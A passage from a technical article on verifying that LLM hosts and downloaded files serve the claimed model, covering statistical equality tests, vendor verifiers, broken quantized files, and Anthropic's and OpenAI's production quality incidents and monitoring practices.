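These error rates come from comparing a model's answers with more answers from the same collection run. An audit normally compares answers from different providers, which is harder. Answers from two different models looked further apart than two sets of answers from the same model 97% of the time when the same-model sets came from one run. This fell to 88% when the same-model sets came from different providers.

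Bruckner could compare 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model. Ten of these pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. A pair can pass that threshold and still be much closer than most pairs of different models, although Bruckner describes the ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do. For example, the distance between GPT-4 on Azure and GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service was 0.392, which is below the median for different models. Llama-3.2-3B differed much more clearly between Cloudflare and Parasail, with a distance of 0.716.

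The test needs only text and a trusted endpoint for comparison, so it also works for closed models. It does not work for models that always reason before answering, because the hidden reasoning changes how they choose the word. Bruckner did not test known quantized copies, so the error rates are for telling models apart, not for detecting lower precision.

### Allowing for harmless rounding

A better way to separate rounding from a real fault is to check how implausible each of the host's tokens is. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, have the evaluator request a greedy reply and then run the prompt and the whole reply through a local copy in one pass. At each position, the test subtracts the logit of the host's token from the highest logit:

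$$d = \max_i z_i - z_{\text{host}}$$

If the host chose the local model's top token, $d$ is zero. As with the margins used to trace faults, rounding could explain a small $d$ but not a large one. The test averages $d$ over many tokens, with a cap so that a few extreme values don't dominate.

Karvonen and colleagues first measured $d$ on setups they considered correct, using different GPUs and different numbers of GPUs, to find out how much variation is harmless. The test then flags a host only if its average $d$ is clearly higher than on those setups.

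The same method works with sampling if both sides use the same random seed. vLLM samples by adding random noise to the logits and picking the token with the highest total, so the seed lets the evaluator recreate the noise. Over 98% of tokens then match. Karvonen and colleagues detected four-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting an eight-bit KV cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because most of the tokens generated with it were identical to the correct ones.

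The result depends on which setups the evaluator accepts as correct, and therefore on how large a difference they treat as harmless. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the transformers library differed from vLLM about as much as an eight-bit KV cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues left transformers out of their main baseline. Even without it, the variation between GPUs hid a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

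Few hosts are likely to reveal how they use a seed, so outside evaluators will mostly use greedy decoding (temperature zero). This can reveal accidental faults, but a dishonest host could use the genuine weights only for requests at temperature zero. Evaluators also need the original model's weights to run the test, and Karvonen and colleagues did not try it with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

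Log-probabilities allow an even cheaper test. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token, and repeat this several times. Averaging the log-probability of each likely token removes much of the noise from batching. The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. It also detects a change of GPU or kernel, so a difference between a host and a local copy may be harmless. The test is therefore better suited to comparing an endpoint with its own earlier results.

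Stronger guarantees need the host's cooperation. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor sends ordinary requests and later asks the host to prove how far the logits behind the replies were from those of the claimed model. The auditor compares these distances across many requests, so rounding does not cause a false alarm. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a proof that would also cover hidden prompts and the sampling rule, without revealing the weights.

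A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor, can also provide evidence by certifying which code and weights it is running. In Cai and colleagues' test with 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced throughput by less than 3%. But the host has to install it and let customers check the certificates. Of the verification methods that *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews, model equality testing is the only one a customer can run alone.

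### Kimi Vendor Verifier

Developers can test hosts of their own models more directly because they know which features are likely to break. Moonshot released the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside Kimi K2.6. Kimi's announcement describes six checks:

| Check | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Settings | Whether the host enforces the required decoding values |
| OCRBench | Basic handling of images, in about five minutes |
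| MMMU Pro | Preparation of many kinds of image |
| AIME 2025 | Very long replies |
| Tool calls | When the model calls tools, and whether the calls are valid |
| SWE-Bench | Complete programming tasks |

A host must pass the settings check before the other checks begin. Moonshot has not released its SWE-Bench check because it depends on a separate isolated environment for running code.

Moonshot uses AIME to catch KV-cache bugs and losses from quantization that short tests miss. A short answer may end before the engine has to reuse any memory, and it has few later tokens for a small cache error to affect. An AIME reply can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and one early mistake can make the final answer wrong.

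The repeated runs make the AIME score fairly precise. Moonshot's own service averaged 98.4% over 32 runs of the 30 problems. With 960 replies, random variation between runs would give a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a host that scored 95% would very probably have a problem.

The tool-call check uses two measures. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that fit the tool's schema. Trigger similarity measures whether the host's model calls tools on the same prompts as Moonshot's service. It is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the host's calls that the official service also made) and recall (the share of the official calls that the host also made):

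$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the official service calls a tool on 800 of 2,000 prompts, the host calls one on 1,000, and 720 prompts are in both groups. The host's precision is 72% (720 of 1,000), its recall is 90% (720 of 800), and the similarity is 0.80. The repaired setup in vLLM's account of debugging Kimi K2, with precision of about 82% and recall of about 85%, would score about 0.83.

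EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the tool-call check for K2 Thinking, gives 0.73 as a rough threshold for acceptance. A perfect score is unrealistic because the replies are sampled, so even the official service would probably not make every decision the same way twice. Both measures are needed, since a host's calls could all be valid but come at the wrong times.

Published results show large differences between hosts. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Moonshot AI in which some hosts of Kimi K2 reached only 61 to 72% similarity. The results table for K2 Thinking in Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* is dated 15 November 2025. With the newer verifier, Moonshot promised to keep an up-to-date public leaderboard. Until the leaderboard is available, a customer should rerun the checks instead of relying on an old table.

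Moonshot took about 15 hours to run the full evaluation, one check after another, on two servers with eight H20 GPUs each. That is reasonable for a company choosing a long-term host, but too slow for a daily check.

Moonshot also has a commercial interest in the comparison because it competes with the hosts it tests. Its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presented the vendor results alongside a claim that the official service gives a "major performance boost" for tool calls. The tool-call check also measures hosts against the official service, so a host that runs the weights correctly but lacks the Enforcer can score lower. The tests are public, so hosts can check the results themselves, and Moonshot says it works with the developers of vLLM and SGLang to fix the faults it finds.

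### Broken files in public registries

Downloading a model avoids a host's hidden changes, but someone has usually converted and quantized the file. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files from Ollama's official library in August 2026. These were all the eligible files of up to 8 gigabytes from 15 model families that can write code.

Seven of the 305 files, or 2.3%, did not work. Six of the files solved none of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval+, and the seventh solved six. The seven files came from only three models: Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (four files), Llama 3.2 1B (two) and Phi-3.5-mini (one). All seven were among the 48 two- and three-bit files of models with at most 4 billion parameters, so about 15% of that group failed.

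The broken files load normally and produce text at normal speed. When prompted for a function that returns the length of a string, one of the Qwen files generated a fluent introduction, the function's name and a description of what it does, but no code to compute the length.

To find the cause, Patodiya downloaded the original weights for the Qwen and Phi models and quantized them with the same method. All five rebuilt files had weights identical to those in the library's files, and they failed too. The failures therefore came from the method's lack of calibration, not from corrupted files.

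Calibration runs a sample text through the model to find which weights have the most influence on its calculations. The quantizer can then keep the rounding errors in those weights small. Patodiya added this step for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and kept everything else the same:

| Quantization level | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---:|---:|
| q2_K | 0 | 106–113 |
| q3_K_S | 0 | 13–30 |
| q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 |
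| q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 |

The scores are out of 164. The ranges cover different calibration texts and, for q3_K_S, calibrated files made by other people. The library's four-bit version solved 132. The same uncalibrated method produced working files for the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, so calibration is not always necessary, and the only safe way to find out is to test each file.

The first version of Patodiya's study wrongly concluded that the conversions were defective, after comparing the broken files with calibrated ones from another source. Telling a damaged file from a bad method requires a comparison file made with the same method.

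A missing chat template can look like the same problem. Two community files of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had no template, so Ollama used a generic one. They solved 16 and 18 of the 164 problems that way, compared with 98 and 101 using the model's own template.

The quick test has 15 programming tasks that every working version in an earlier set of Qwen2.5-Coder files could solve. Generating the answers takes about 30 seconds per file. Patodiya proposes accepting a file that solves at least nine tasks. None of the seven broken files solved more than two. Patodiya also examined 66 files that had passed and found none broken.

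Passing the 15-task test rules out near-total failure in writing Python, but not a moderate loss of quality. The two-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 13 of the 15 tasks but only 10 of 49 others, while a four-bit version solved 28 of those 49. Comparing a file with a higher-precision version can also miss a problem, because both may be bad. All 12 DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B files scored poorly, including the 16-bit one, so Patodiya left them out of the seven.

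For models that don't write code, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a sample text, may give an early warning. The five broken files from the Qwen and Phi models had 27 to 5,700 times the perplexity of their 16-bit versions, while the four-bit files were within about 5%. But perplexity is only a rough guide, since one calibrated Qwen file solved 76 problems even though its perplexity was about six times the original's.

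A matching checksum cannot replace these tests, because it shows only that a download is identical to the library's file, which may itself be broken. In October 2026, the library still had the original versions of the five files that Patodiya rebuilt.

### Finding the reason for a difference

A failed test is not evidence that a host is cheating. The missing space at Hugging Face, the missing DeepSeek template and Azure's outdated vLLM all changed results with no sign of intent. Bruckner presents the differences between providers as statistical findings, not accusations, because updated weights or disclosed quantization could explain them.

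The evaluator can check the simplest causes first. Many hosts report how many tokens the prompt contained. If that number differs from the local count for the same messages, the host may be using another template or adding a system prompt. Raw replies can reveal missing spaces, cut-off endings and stray markers. Sending the same requests to a second host helps show whether the local reference is at fault.

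If the difference remains, the evaluator can test possible causes on the local copy. For example, they could run it with four-bit weights, a lower temperature and a generic template in turn, and use MMD to measure which version's outputs are closest to the host's. A close match suggests a cause but does not prove it, because different changes can have similar effects or hide each other. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its tokens had the same average log-probability as the original's, which defeated a test based on that average.

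A host that intends to cheat can pass a test it recognises by sending known benchmark questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues call this benchmark evasion. Evaluators can make evasion harder by using prompts from their own application and sending them at irregular times among ordinary requests.

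## Watching a live service for silent loss of quality

The operator of a hosted endpoint can change its software, hardware or routing the day after it passes a check, without changing the weights. In April 2024, after users complained that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote, in a comment that Willison (2024) quotes. The following year, complaints led Anthropic to find three faults that its tests had missed, none of them caused by the weights.

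### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that the company runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Customers reach Claude through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

The first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing some servers for prompts of up to a million tokens, and 0.8% of ordinary requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to them by mistake. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to these servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The postmortem does not explain why these servers gave worse replies to short prompts.

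The routing was also "sticky", so after one message went to the wrong kind of server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too. Some users therefore had much worse service than you would expect from the overall share of misrouted requests, while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Misrouting was much rarer on Bedrock, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI, where it stayed below 0.0004%.

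On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its TPU servers. A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and code sometimes contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

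### The top-k fault

The third fault affected the choice of the next token. Claude models are too large for one chip, so the sampler has to sort probabilities spread across dozens of chips. To avoid a slow exact sort, Anthropic used an approximate top-k operation, which finds the most likely tokens quickly but may make mistakes among the less likely ones. Those mistakes should hardly affect the text, but in August 2025 the operation sometimes dropped the most likely token.

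An earlier problem had hidden this fault. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The models computed probabilities in BF16, but the part of a TPU that does these calculations works natively in FP32, so Google's XLA compiler may by default keep some values in FP32 to save time. Two operations that had to agree on the most probable token could therefore use different precisions.

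An invented example, using a number from PyTorch's precision tutorial, shows how a token can disappear this way. Suppose the top token's score is 1.00390625. FP32 can store this exactly, but BF16 has one binary digit too few and rounds it to 1. One operation finds the highest score in FP32, and the next keeps only tokens whose BF16 score is at least that high. The top token's BF16 score is now too low, so the second operation removes the token when it should have kept it.

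Anthropic added a workaround for temperature zero after its service lost tokens in 2024. In August 2025, its engineers traced the problem to mixed precision, rewrote the sampling code, and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been masking a separate bug in the approximate top-k operation, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Removing the workaround exposed this bug, so mixed precision contributed to the 2025 fault only indirectly.

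The top-k bug was hard to reproduce because it appeared and disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. According to Anthropic, the code that reproduced the bug gave the correct result on an ordinary CPU. The company confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests were also affected, although it never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4. It switched to an exact top-k operation, which had become fast enough to use, and moved more of the sampling to FP32.

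### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also try the model themselves, and a small "canary" group gets the change first. The company gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray word in the middle of a calculation may not change the final number, and many scoring programs check only that number. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic admits that it relied on them too much.

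User reports were confusing because each fault had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. They also had limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Willison (2025) notes that the rules protecting users' privacy also kept engineers from seeing the failures.

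Detailed reports from users helped narrow the search. In *Model output quality* (2025), the public status notice for the incident, Anthropic thanks users for helping isolate the first two bugs it describes. Reports about Opus 3 then led the company to reverse the sampling change for that model on 12 September.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions, and it said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticized an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. His criticism is fair for the top-k operation, because a test can compare the operation's results with an exact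 sort for many batch sizes, and any missing top token is a clear failure. But the top-k bug depended on the surrounding operations, so a unit test could have passed while the full system failed.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next incident involved the application around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. The company found that the API and the software that runs the model were unaffected.

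Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can later refer to its reasons for previous edits and tool calls. The service also caches the prompt but drops the cached copy after inactivity, so if a user returns after more than an hour, it has to process the whole conversation again. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to reduce this processing by removing old reasoning once, when the user returned.

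Because of a bug, Claude Code also removed old reasoning on every later turn, instructing the API with each request to delete all but the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current task disappeared. Claude continued to work with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and strange tool choices.

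The bug also caused repeated cache misses. Suppose one request contains the reasoning from turn 8, and the next drops it but keeps the reasoning from turn 9. The two prompts match only up to where the turn 8 reasoning began, so the service has to recompute everything after that point. Only the first request after the break would have missed the cache in the intended design. Anthropic believes the extra misses explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

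The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole product and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which most tests would not include. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce: one affected message queuing on internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed it even when they tested the public version. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

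The other two changes were deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly lower quality and much shorter waits. Most users kept the new default, but Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April after complaints.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final reply. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

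Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full. Outsiders can't check this, because most of the evidence is inside the company. If the API was unaffected, a customer who tested only the API would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

### Reports from other developers

OpenAI investigated a similar rise in complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found several smaller problems but no single large fault. One was a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the model's choice of tokens so that the output has a required form. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and some replies switched language mid-sentence. One explanation of some code began in English and ended in Korean. The team estimated that this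 affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

OpenAI also ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slightly worse results on some older machines. A statistical analysis of which users kept using Codex gave this finding some support, and OpenAI removed those machines. The analysis would have been weak evidence on its own, since users on different hardware may differ in other ways.

Long sessions also caused problems. When a conversation nearly fills the model's context window, Codex has the model summarize it and start again from the summary, which is called compaction. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. More sessions were using compaction over time, so users could see worse results even if the model and engine stayed the same. OpenAI improved the summaries and added a warning to keep conversations short.

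The team also compared the raw tokens that reached the engine across several months of API versions. It found two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions and, after further analysis, concluded that the line breaks did not affect performance.

At least one problem remained after the investigation. The developer Fitch traced severe slowdowns to a security change that first appeared in a Codex release on 1 October 2025. The change removed settings that programs use to find their software libraries, so tools started by Codex could load a different library and run much more slowly. Fitch reported the cause in January 2026, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day. The change did not affect the model, so testing only the model's answers would not have found the fault.

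Heavy traffic can also expose faults. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* describes garbled text, repetition and rare characters in replies from GLM-5, a model made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Users saw these problems during complex coding tasks, on a service that handles hundreds of millions of coding-agent calls a day.

### How an average hides a rare fault

Suppose a healthy service answers 80% of test questions correctly, but a fault lowers accuracy to 40% on the requests it affects. If it affects 1% of requests, the average score is:

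$$0.99 \times 80\% + 0.01 \times 40\% = 79.6\%$$

The score drops by only 0.4 points, although the affected requests are half as likely to get a correct answer. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the score is about 1.3 points, so the drop would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

The table shows how the result changes with the share of requests affected. The last column gives the number of questions needed in each of two independent runs, one before the fault and one after, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% threshold:

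| Requests affected | Average score | Drop in points | Questions per run |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 79.6% | 0.4 | about 160,000 |
| 5% | 78.0% | 2.0 | about 6,500 |
| 16% | 73.6% | 6.4 | about 680 |
| 100% | 40.0% | 40.0 | about 20 |

Asking the same questions in both runs would help. Kübler and colleagues found that harmless hardware changes altered about 2.5% of results. With that much background variation, a paired test would need about 14,000 questions to detect the 1% fault, which is still a large test to repeat every day.

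The last row shows the benefit of testing groups of servers separately. If all the affected requests go to one group, a test of that group alone needs only about 20 questions, and 50 would leave little doubt. The operator needs to send enough questions to each group, but doesn't have to know in advance which one is faulty.

A fault in 1% of requests can reach many users. If each request has an independent 1% chance of failure, a person who sends 100 messages has a 63% chance of getting at least one bad reply. Sticky routing concentrates the failures on fewer people, who may then get bad replies for a whole conversation.

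### Monitoring the production service

The operator should run evaluations through the same application, router and load balancer customers use, because a test sent directly to a known server cannot detect a routing fault. With sticky routing, the test program should also open a new session for each question, or most of its requests may go to the same server. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the setup customers had. After the 2026 faults, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code.

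The operator should record the hardware, server group, region, engine version and application version for each result, and can then calculate a score for each combination as well as an overall average. Five types of hardware, four regions and two application versions make 40 groups, and at a 5% threshold about two of them would look faulty by chance. The operator should therefore retest a suspicious group with new questions before removing it from service.

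User reports need the same labels. OpenAI's improved feedback command let engineers trace a bad conversation to the hardware that produced it, and they began to sort through more than 100 reports a day. A dated record of every change to the service is just as important, because engineers can then check what changed on the day complaints suddenly rose.

Fixed probe prompts can find some faults with far fewer requests than a benchmark. For example, the operator can ask for a short English reply and automatically check it for characters from other scripts. If a fault visibly corrupts 1% of replies, 300 requests have a 95% chance of producing at least one corrupted reply. Another probe is a prompt with an obvious next token, such as the next day of the week after "Monday, Tuesday,". With greedy decoding, any other token is suspicious. These probes should run alongside ordinary traffic at different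 times of day, because the top-k bug appeared only at certain batch sizes.

Where log-probabilities are available, the one-letter test by Chauvin and colleagues can reveal smaller changes and is cheap enough to run often. Short probes can't replace a broad evaluation, however. For example, Anthropic's limit on reply length would probably not have affected a one-word answer.

Some tests have to reproduce the long sessions and breaks of a real working day. One test can start a coding task, wait for more than an hour and then continue for several turns. Claude Code was meant to drop old reasoning on the first turn after the break, so only the later turns could reveal the bug. The test should inspect the prompt on each later turn and record how many tokens came from the cache. One large cache miss after the break is normal, but a miss on every turn is not. Other test sessions should be long enough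 to go through compaction several times.

A gradual rollout limits the damage from faults that these tests miss. The operator gives the change to a small random group of users and compares them with a similar group still on the old version. Both groups should include every type of hardware. The trial also has to last long enough for the fault to appear. For example, a 30-minute trial could not have exposed a bug triggered by an hour of inactivity. Anthropic already tested changes on small "canary" groups in 2025 and faults still got through, so a small first release also needs a sensitive way to measure its effects. Anthropic's newer rules for changes that might reduce quality include a waiting period and a broader set of evaluations. Changes to load balancing and server settings need similar care, since both caused problems in 2025.

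Customers usually can't see the hardware or the list of changes, and public notices may give few details. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) began with a notice that listed three affected API components but did not say whether replies were worse or only slower. A customer can run a few dozen fixed tasks every day through the same application its users use, and save the raw replies with the time, model name and application version. If the results change, sending the same tasks directly to the API helps show whether the fault is in the application or in the layers beneath it.
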